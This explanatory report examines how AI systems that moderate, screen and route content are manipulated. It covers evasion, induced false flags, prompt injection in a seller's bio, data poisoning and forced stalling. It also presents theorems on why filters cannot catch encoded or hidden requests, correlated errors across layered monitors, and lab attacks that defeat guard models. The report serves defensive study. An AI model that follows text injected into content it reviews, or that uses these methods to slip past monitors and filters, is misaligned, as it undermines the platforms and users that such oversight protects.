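# Manipulating the AI systems that moderate and route content: attacks, consequences and safeguards

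## How AI moderates and routes content, and how it can be manipulated

Content moderation means deciding which posts, adverts, messages and accounts an online service keeps, restricts or removes. Software has done part of this work for many years. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, traces the practice from spam filters and lists of banned words, through tools that recognise known images of child abuse, to the AI that Facebook described in 2017 for finding violent extremist posts. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators and platforms relied more on automation, which they continued to do after the emergency ended.

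Similar models judge whether a file, message or activity is malicious (threat detection) and decide which AI model, queue or person handles a request (routing). In moderation, threat detection and routing, other software acts on the model's verdict, often before a person has checked it. People who gain from a wrong verdict can write inputs that cause one.

EU law obliges hosting services to send users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict something, and the European Commission publishes these statements in a database. The Commission counted 3.8 billion of them from 367 platforms over the 180 days to early September 2026, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The database does not cover posts that a model wrongly lets through, because these generate no statement. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI did half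 of all content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, by June 2026. Meta wanted to pass 90% for some content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### One post, from upload to appeal

On a platform that bans counterfeit goods, a user might upload a photo of a fake designer watch with a caption offering it for sale.

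The check that takes the least computing power compares content with a match list, which holds digital fingerprints of content the platform has already banned. Software turns a photo into a short string of characters, called a hash, and looks for it in the list. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the professional association for trust-and-safety staff, distinguishes exact from perceptual hashes. Changing a single pixel completely changes an exact hash, so only perfect copies match. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar strings, so a resized copy of a known photo can still match. Platforms also use shared lists, most famously for child abuse images, where effectively no context would make a known picture acceptable.

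The watch photo is new, so it matches nothing and goes on to a classifier, a model that gives an input a score or a label. Suppose the score is 0.72, meaning the model estimates a 72% probability of a violation. The platform has to choose one or more thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that could send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If our platform removes posts that score at least 0.95 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, the watch photo goes to a person. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that the company uses separate software for prediction and enforcement. One model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and an enforcement system then deletes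 the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers.

Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes automation that sends each case to human reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, and ranks cases so that potential offline harm and large audiences come first. A case about a counterfeit watch would probably wait longer. Meta also trains its models on the reviewers' decisions.

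If the reviewer takes the post down, the seller can appeal. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the EU law's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own appeal systems and won about 30% of the time. People presumably contest the decisions they think they can overturn, so that figure isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole.

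### What each kind of model reads

A fingerprint matcher checks only a file's bytes or visual pattern, so it can't distinguish a propaganda clip from a news report that shows the clip.

A small trained classifier analyses the text, picture or sound itself. Engineers train it to approximate the labels that reviewers have given to examples, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". The model learns the platform's rule only from these labels, so when the policy changes, the platform generally has to relabel examples and retrain the model.

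A language model working from a written policy reads much more. The prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and the example prompt also includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The platform still compares a probability, P(violation | instruction, policy, content), with a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free, downloadable models of this type, which apply whatever policy a developer supplies when they classify content, so a platform can change the rules by editing a document. However, TechInformed noted that large classifiers trained on labelled data can still do better on some complex risks, and that computing cost and delay can prevent a platform from running such a model all the time.

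Hence the cascade, in which a cheap model screens everything and passes only some inputs to a costlier model or a person. How much to pass on is partly a question of money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets it up as a choice between trusting a language model's verdict and escalating it to human review, given the cost of an uncaught mistake and the cost of a review. In the simplest case, a verdict is correct with probability p and the reviewer is always right. Trusting the verdict then costs (1 − p) × (cost of a mistake) on average, and review is worth paying for whenever

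p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake).

If a review costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $10, the platform would accept without review any verdict that is at least 95% likely to be right. The weak point is the estimate of that probability, p. A platform tunes the estimate on a sample of past cases, and an attacker looks for an input that gets a wrong verdict with a high p, so that no reviewer will see it.

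### The same structure in threat detectors and routers

Security products work in much the same way. They compare files with signatures of known malware, use a trained model to score new files, and block those that score above a threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a similar commercial detector of phishing pages. Several models examine different aspects of a page's image, and security analysts review pages with uncertain results.

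A router determines where to send content. Meta's software, for example, matches posts to reviewers by language, and other routers send easy questions to a cheap chatbot and hard ones to an expensive model. Some AI companies now run safety routers, which send requests judged risky to a less capable model or block them. As in moderation, the system gives a user's input a score or label, which automatically determines what happens to it.

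### The two kinds of error

A moderation system produces a false negative when it passes harmful content as harmless, and a false positive when it treats harmless content as harmful. Meta illustrates the difficulty of avoiding both errors with three nearly identical pictures. The first carries a false health headline. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top, and should also be removed. In the third, two small wording changes make the headline true. Software tuned to catch the screenshot may also remove the corrected version, while software tuned to spare the corrected version may miss the screenshot.

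A single accuracy figure can hide both missed violations and wrongful flags. If 10,000 of a million posts break the rules, a classifier that catches 90% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will catch 9,000 violations, miss 1,000, and flag 9,900 good posts. Its accuracy is 98.9%, yet more than half of the posts it flags break no rules. Specialists therefore report recall (the share of violations caught, here 90%) separately from precision (the share of flags that are right, here 48%). Raising the threshold for flagging usually increases precision but lowers recall. Meta moved toward a higher threshold in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg said, in a statement Kayyali quotes, that its filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content".

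### Five ways to manipulate the verdict

The watch seller's most obvious move is evasion, which means changing an input so that the system lets harmful content through. He might put a decorative border round the photo. Buyers still see a watch, but the photo's fingerprint may no longer match the one on the list. TSPA gives borders, added noise and small changes to the pitch of audio as common examples.

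Attackers can also cause a wrong flag on purpose, called an induced false positive, to silence a person or stop a process. They can sometimes build a file with the same perceptual hash as a quite different file. TSPA warns that bad actors can use such collisions to hide banned material, and also to trick people into posting something harmless that triggers a penalty for a serious violation. For example, a shopkeeper could lose her account for reposting a kitten photo that a rival sent her.

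In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the material under review that a language model takes as an instruction. Suppose the seller adds a line to his bio telling any AI reviewer that head office has already approved the shop. A human reviewer would dismiss the claim, but a language model may follow it because the platform's instructions and the seller's bio arrive in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to this mixing of instructions with data. In the example prompt above, the seller controls the account name, the bio and the recent posts.

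Data poisoning acts earlier, on the examples or feedback a model learns from. The taxonomy cites a 2008 attack on spam filters in which researchers created junk mail containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on the junk learned to treat those words as suspicious and began to block real messages that contained them. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. Anyone can submit files to the services that collect malware samples, and those services label the files themselves.

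Lastly, an attacker can try to make the model refuse or stall, so that it gives no verdict. A post might ask the model to count to a million first, so that the check runs out of time. Vassilev and colleagues list time-consuming tasks and forced empty outputs among the attacks researchers have demonstrated on language-model systems. A refusal can also prevent a verdict, if the model answers that it cannot discuss the material when the software needs "safe" or "unsafe".

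When the checking model gives no usable verdict, the outcome depends on a choice the system's designers made beforehand. A system that fails open lets the content through, and one that fails closed holds it back. If the platform fails open, stalling the model works as well for the seller as evading it. If it fails closed, his own advert is stuck, but someone who wants to obstruct other people can stall the model on their material or fill the queue of held posts. One setting probably doesn't suit every service, since delaying a flood warning could do far more harm than delaying a holiday photo.

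NIST classifies attacks by what they damage. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, an availability breakdown denies other people timely use of the system, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. The five manipulations fit into this scheme, but NIST's "evasion" covers a change to any class the attacker chooses, so it includes causing content to be wrongly flagged as well as wrongly allowed.

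| Manipulation | What the attacker controls | Closest term in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The item under review | Evasion (integrity) |
| Induced false positive | An item that the victim posts or depends on | Evasion (integrity) |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads along with its instructions | Indirect prompt injection |
| Data poisoning | Training examples, labels or feedback | Data poisoning (integrity or availability) |
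| Refusal or stalling | The item, or text inside it | Availability attack |

### Who does this, and with what access

Most of the motives are familiar from older kinds of fraud and harassment. Scammers and sellers of banned goods want to reach more people, and malware authors want their malware delivered. A job applicant may want a better ranking from an automated screener. People who cause false flags usually want someone else to lose an account, a sale or an audience. Users may manipulate routers to get an answer that the safety router would have blocked, or to get the expensive model for a simple question.

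Attackers differ more in what they know about the system. The taxonomy calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker closer to the everyday one, who has an ordinary account, knows nothing about the moderation model, and sees only whether a post was classified as safe or unsafe, plus a confidence score where the service shows one.

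Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods, which don't require access to a model's internals, can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also practise on a substitute model and reuse the successful inputs on the real target, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Free downloadable moderation models make this easier, at least against platforms that use the same model or a closely related one. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Those who got the phishing detector to class their pages as uncertain had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

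### Attacks and accidents

AI moderation systems make many mistakes without anyone attacking them. TSPA cites a case in which Facebook's AI mistook pictures of onions for nudity. Leaked Meta documents contained a much more serious example. According to both Kayyali and EFF, algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time, though the wording leaves it unclear whether that is a share of the deletions or of the posts examined. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy, which covers only adversarial use.

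Accidental errors are still good evidence of what happens after a wrong verdict, because the enforcement software receives a label or a score with no record of why the model got it wrong. A post that the model mislabels as terrorist content goes through the same removal, penalty and appeal whether the cause was poor Arabic training data or a rival who deliberately fooled the model. Past accidents can therefore show how far the effects of a mistake spread and how long people take to undo them.

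Accidental and average error rates are poor guides to how often manipulation succeeds. Attackers choose their inputs, repeat the ones that work and pick their moment, whereas accidental errors occur wherever the model happens to be weak. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta staff complained in November 2026 that the company's AI systems often remove posts they shouldn't. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content. Even if that average is right, the error rate could be far higher on posts built to mislead the model.

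## What theory says about filters that face an adversary

For the simplest filters, which add up a weight for each word, it is easy to calculate how little an attacker has to change.

### A filter that adds up words

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an advert for pills scores 7. The spammer appends five harmless words worth −0.5 each, which lowers the score to 4.5. The filter now passes the message with the sales pitch intact.

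In a naive Bayes filter, long the most popular type, the weights come from counting words in old mail:

weight = log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate mail)].

A word that appears five times as often in legitimate mail as in spam gets a weight of about −1.6. The filter is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, so a few words common in legitimate mail can cancel out the words of an obvious sales pitch.

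Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. Their simulated spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 unit for each added word, so up to 20 words were worth adding. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages. After the spammer added the best available words, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that anticipates tampering by estimating, for each incoming message, how likely it is that a spammer altered a different message to produce it. That filter missed 93 of the altered messages and flagged no legitimate mail.

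This defence requires the filter's designers to know the spammer's costs, and the spammer to play optimally against a filter that he believes hasn't adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, the game never settled. The spammer dropped words once his overuse had made them signs of spam, then went back to them when they looked harmless again.

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much this protects a filter, using two trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers. A spammer with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, chosen by comparing public collections of spam and ordinary text. Adding random dictionary words was counterproductive because so much spam already contained them. A spammer who could send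 test messages and see which were blocked needed only about 30 words. Finding the most effective words took more than 60,000 test messages, which is a reasonable number for someone sending 10 million emails but not for someone attacking 1,000 mailboxes.

One of the two filters missed 31% less ordinary spam than the other but was easier to beat with test messages. Adding nine well-chosen words got half the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for the less accurate filter, because the more accurate filter gave some individual words much larger weights. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter resisted attack. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, and retraining on attacked messages restored it to roughly the original level. Retraining helps only if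 the filter's owner can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, also proved a result about linear filters that check which words are present. Assume that every word added or removed counts equally as one change, and that the attacker has one message the filter blocks, one it accepts, and the ability to test any variation. He can then find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests he needs grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of words. He doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, which matters because even working out whether a particular word ever affects the verdict can be computationally intractable. The result doesn't extend to every classifier, since some non-linear rules would require an infeasibly long search.

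In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so neither the simple sum nor the proof applies. However, a neural classifier still produces a score that the platform compares with a threshold, and an attacker can learn from its verdicts and make whatever changes his readers won't mind. Dilution with harmless text works against some networks but not others. *LongGuard* (2026) compared 15 guard models, which label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, on long inputs. The performance of two of them, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, collapsed, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard stayed robust. As harmless filler grew, lower attention to the harmful passage was associated with weaker "unsafe" scores, and weaker scores with more misses, even after the researchers controlled for length. These are correlations, but they look a lot like the good-word attack, and the robust models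 suggest that the weakness is avoidable.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A better filter can fix many of these failures. Theorists have studied whether any filter could catch everything, mostly for filters that check users' prompts to a chatbot or the chatbot's replies.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Since language models read and write code, the theorem implies that no filter can correctly decide for every program whether it is malware. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have finite memory and handle inputs of limited length.

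Their other argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a chatbot will re-encode its answer in any way the user asks, and the filter must treat an encoded answer as forbidden whenever the plain answer is forbidden and the user can decode it. Any permitted text stands for a forbidden one under some code, so a filter that doesn't know which codes the user knows must block everything or pass everything. The logic is sound, but the requirement is extreme, since it makes even a remark about the weather suspect because someone may have given it a secret meaning. A platform that moderates public posts can usually ignore that possibility, because a post that only a few insiders can decode will have little effect on a general audience.

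A more practical worry in the same paper is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A filter that checks one exchange at a time never receives anything forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want companies to treat filtering as a security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, and to stop expecting a classifier to solve it.

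Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based their argument on a gap in computing power. They proved that there are language models for which no much faster filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The filter sits outside the model. Its designers may query the model during training, but the filter can't inspect the model's internal weights.
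- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Harmless prompts are very varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. (Otherwise it could simply block everything.)
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel.

To solve the standard time-lock puzzle, the solver computes r^(2^t) mod n. She starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each squaring. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, she reaches 16 after ten squarings. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so he can take a shortcut. He divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets the remainder 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. When n is the product of two very large primes, nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a solver who can't factor n.

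The proof then hides a harmful request in the random choices behind an innocent text:

1. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose among possible next words.
2. The attacker replaces those bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, the bits still look random.
3. The program therefore writes prompts that look just like its usual ones, perhaps a request for a poem.
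4. The guarded model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
5. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it blocked these prompts, it would have to block harmless ones at practically the same rate.

Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check the model's output, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies only where harm is very hard to recognise, as in their example of a long business plan that subtly recommends dropping clients with certain characteristics. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to see in the output.

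The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't show that evasion is easy in practice. The disguised prompt is easy to write, but it works only against a model that recovers hidden bits, solves the puzzle and follows the result. Ball, Gluch and colleagues constructed such a model on paper and acknowledged that its behaviour may be contrived. In the published version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they argued that a filter imposed from outside ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good reply to anyone who promises a guarantee for all models, but the owner of a particular chatbot can't use it to estimate how many attacks the filter will miss or how much effort each one will take.

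Experiments using much cruder methods provide evidence that the computing gap matters in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put forbidden requests into a simple letter code. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok didn't decode the requests, but the models behind them did, and answered. A company can fix this particular weakness by enabling the filter to decode such requests, but it can't give the filter unlimited time. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that filters have to accept or reject a prompt quickly, after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason about it at length.

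These theorems apply most directly to guard models and safety routers. When a platform moderates posts written for people, there is no model behind the filter that could decode a hidden message. Computing power still limits what the platform can catch, because any post that the first model in a cascade clears never reaches the later one, which uses more computing power.

### How a failing filter can look like a quiet day

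If some evasion will always succeed, the operator needs to notice when it becomes common. The number of flags is a poor way to detect this because violations are rare.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 break the rules. Its classifier detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts. It therefore flags 9,500 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, for a total of 19,490. If attackers then find a method that cuts detection to 20%, correct flags fall to 2,000, wrong flags stay at 9,990, and the total drops to 11,990. The platform now misses 8,000 violations a day, up from 500, but its dashboard shows 38% fewer flags.

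A manager could easily take that for good news. Comparing it with a day when violations really fell shows that checking the flagged posts wouldn't tell the manager which had happened either.

| | Normal day | Detection cut to 20% | Genuinely quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,105 |
| Right flags | 9,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,998 |
| Total flags | 19,490 | 11,990 | 11,998 |
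| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 17% | 17% |
| Violations missed | 500 | 8,000 | 105 |

The number of correct flags is the number of violations multiplied by the detection rate. A fall in either has the same effect on the queue of flagged posts, so even a perfect review of every flag couldn't distinguish an attack that evades detection from a day with fewer violations. The two cases differ only in the posts that the system passed, which is the reason for sampling those posts at random. The operator also can't assume that the true number of violations is stable. *“In vivo” spam filtering* lists skewed and changing class proportions among the problems of running a filter on live mail.

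In the spam experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, the ordinary filter flagged 389 messages before the attack, of which 387 were spam. Afterwards it flagged two, both legitimate. A drop that large would be easy to notice, but on the imaginary platform the 9,990 wrong flags would keep the total high even if detection failed completely.

Smaller attacks would be even harder to notice. If the attackers account for only 1,000 of the 10,000 violations and all of theirs get through, the platform loses 950 correct flags, about 5% of all flags that day. Ordinary day-to-day variation could probably hide that.

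### Two layers that miss the same posts

An obvious response is to add another check. Suppose a text classifier and a language model both screen every post, each misses 5% of violations, and a violation gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(language model misses, given that the classifier missed).

If a classifier and a language model each miss 5% of violations and make their mistakes independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. But some posts are hard for both, for instance because they use new slang. If the language model misses 40% of the posts that the classifier missed, 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% get past both, eight times as much. Out of 10,000 violations a day, that is 200 instead of 25, though still fewer than the 500 that the classifier alone would miss. If the language model checks only the posts that the classifier flags,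 it can't catch any of those 500.

The 40% is an invented figure, but in this example it implies a correlation between the two layers' errors close to what two studies of language models found. That correlation is (0.02 − 0.05²) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.37, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors the expected number would have been less than one item in the whole test. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels in online shopping, found a correlation of 0.36. Neither task was content moderation, so the 40% is still only a plausible guess.

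Both papers convert the correlation ρ into a number of effective votes, which is how many independent judges would be worth as much as the n correlated ones:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the 21 configurations to about 2.6. As n grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so at a correlation of 0.36 even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Reducing the correlation is more efficient than adding judges. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Using different families therefore helps, but the errors are still far from independent. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

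Broader studies confirm that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

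These percentages can't replace the 40% in the two-layer calculation because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The calculation requires the rate at which both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, "violation" and "no violation", two wrong models always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with another complication, which is that accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers therefore measured

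similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

using the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. Across 130 models, similarity increased with capability, even between models from different developers. The data are multiple-choice tests of models that were available by early 2025, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. If the trend has continued, platforms that replace both of their layers with stronger models will miss fewer posts at each layer but gain less from having two.

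Models are also worse at checking other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers, and every judge gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that would make the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. A language model that audits another model's moderation decisions would presumably approve some errors for the same reason.

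Many systems send a case to a person when their models disagree. That rule fails when the models all give the same wrong answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that many of a group's high-risk errors were unanimous, and often highly confident, so checking for low confidence would often miss them too.

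Checks built around a single AI model can also fail together when they rely on signals from that model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) examines seven layered defences around one language model. Several depend on the model's internal signals or word probabilities, so an input that makes the model behave unusually could mislead all of those at once. The paper treats the size of this effect as something to measure, because the number of layers doesn't show it.

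None of these correlations come from questions chosen to defeat a pair of models. For posts that an attacker has tested against both layers, the language model's miss rate could be far above 40%. If it reached 100%, the second layer would add no protection against that attacker, even if it still caught most of other users' violations.

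## Laboratory tests of models that moderate posts

Researchers disguise posts themselves to measure how often moderating models fail on them. In an early test, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues misspelled or broke up the insults in sample comments, which cut the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective API gave them from 79% or more to 20% or less (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since then. Google will close the tool after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Newer experiments mostly target language models, and some let the attacker learn from each of the model's decisions.

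### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 moderating models against an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on how the defence responds. The researchers started with 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts contained spam, abuse, or advertisements for gambling, pornography or other sites. Their writers had disguised them, for instance with sound-alike or coded expressions, and the posts had passed the platforms' moderation before other users reported them. The researchers sorted them into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar content and disguises.

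They then ran a loop on each cluster:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to one shared strategy.
2. The moderating model passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the original harmful intent still is.
4. Another model analyses the failures and proposes a new strategy, which the attacker keeps only if it scores better on the same posts.

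An attacker could get any post through by deleting everything harmful in it, so Jian and colleagues count only readable successes:

success rate = (rewrites that pass moderation and score at least 0.5 for recognisable intent) ÷ (all rewrites).

If a moderator passes 17 of 20 rewrites, but 3 of those 17 are so garbled that they score below 0.5, the success rate is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%.

After 12 rounds, attacks succeeded on average 80.3% of the time against seven leading language models and 91.2% against six small ones. Among the leading models, the rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (73.0%), with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost as low, and highest for GLM 5.1 (88.8%). Attacks on the leading models succeeded least often with abusive posts (62.5%) and most often with pornography (91.7%) and gambling and fraud (89.8%), where coded language gives the attacker more options.

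The 0.5 cut-off relies on a language model's estimate of what people would recognise, so human judges checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They recognised harmful intent in 84% of the rewrites that the comparison model had classed as readable and 77% of those it had classed as unreadable. Jian and colleagues therefore call their success rates a conservative lower bound, but that doesn't quite follow. If the checked sample is typical, about 67% of all rewrites tested against the leading models passed moderation, were classed as readable and had harmful intent that people could recognise. Those classed as unreadable could add at most another 15 percentage points, and fewer if the moderators blocked many of the remaining rewrites. A success rate based on human judgement would then be between 67% and 83%, which is still very high.

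An attack's success rate depends on the model the attacker uses as well as on the moderator. Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to write and refine the attacks, partly because it refuses less often than the strongest models. When they replaced it with Qwen3-32B, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0% to 39.9%. With GPT-5.5, the rate fell to 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions.

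The benchmark has no harmless posts, so a model that blocked everything would get a perfect score. It is also entirely in Chinese, and the disguises that work in other languages may differ.

### What a single attempt misses

For comparison, Jian and colleagues submitted the original posts to the seven leading models once. The models missed 38.4% on average, less than half the rate after 12 rounds of rewriting. GPT-5.5 missed 31.7% of the originals, but the attacker succeeded against it 73.1% of the time after rewriting. The moderators had the same instructions in both tests, so lenient instructions can't explain the gap.

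Even 38.4% is probably much higher than these models would miss among ordinary violations, because every post in the collection had already beaten a platform's moderation. A static test, which uses a fixed set of posts, can therefore include real evasion and still understate the weakness. It measures whether a model recognises disguises that people have already used, while an attacker needs only one disguise that the model doesn't recognise. Suppose a new disguise has a 20% chance of getting through. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 12 would work is

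1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%.

Real attackers apply what they learn from earlier attempts to later ones, so their attempts aren't independent. In the experiment, success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so even a short adaptive test would reveal much of the problem.

The static test missed some weaknesses. In one cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the leading models caught every original, but the average evasion rate after rewriting was 85.7%. In a cluster that steered readers to social media contacts, the average rose from zero to 94.2%. A platform that used the static results to decide where to improve its moderation would have overlooked both clusters.

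Attackers could also practise on a substitute model. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini and submitted them unchanged to one of the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, about 70% of their success rate against the original target.

### Text that people read easily and models misread

Yang and colleagues put short harmful phrases into friendly reviews of hotels, films and other products, and used visual formatting to make the harmful words stand out. They had people judge readability. Readers notice the marked words and join them up, but a moderation model usually processes the text in sequence and lacks much of the visual information.

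The researchers recruited 370 people. The first 120 compared 108 formats, and the other 250 tested the best 21 by typing out any harmful words they noticed. With the most readable format, 92% of participants recognised the hidden message.

One attempt with that format defeated most of the moderation systems. Llama Guard 3 caught 91% of the hateful phrases in their original form and none after formatting. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 98.5% to 4.4%. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety was among the most robust, but its rate fell from 87% to 12%. When the attacker could try up to three formats, all of which at least 86% of participants could read, detection fell below 1% across the evaluated systems.

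Part of this effect comes from dilution, which also worked on spam filters twenty years ago. Mixing harmful words into a friendly review, with no formatting, evaded Perspective about 70% of the time, and adding formatting raised that to 99%. Older attacks that alter characters or swap words evaded GPT-4o, a modern language model, only 8% to 10% of the time. Newer language models seem to handle many of the misspellings that fooled Perspective in 2017, but remain vulnerable to dilution and formatting.

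The 92% comes from people who knew the study was about harmful language and were looking for it. Participants in two control surveys with only harmless text reported harm about 3% of the time, so guessing doesn't explain the result. Someone scrolling quickly through reviews might still miss the message. The formatting is also a weakness for the attacker, because a system that checked an image of the post as displayed might pick up the same cues as a reader.

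### False feedback from a reviewer

In some moderation workflows, a language model gives a first verdict, a reviewer comments, and the model decides again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, examined the effect of fabricated reviewer comments. The comments claimed that a trained human annotator had chosen the opposite label. Some also changed the rule for what counts as hateful, gave an invented explanation, or did both. The post stayed the same.

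The researchers used two collections of English posts. This table shows the share of posts in one collection that each model judged correctly, before and after the false comments that most reduced that model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Hateful posts, before → after | Harmless posts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 89% → 54% | 80% → 34% |
| Claude-4.5 | 83% → 34% | 89% → 41% |
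| Gemma4-E4B | 65% → 60% | 91% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% → 38% | 67% → 6% |
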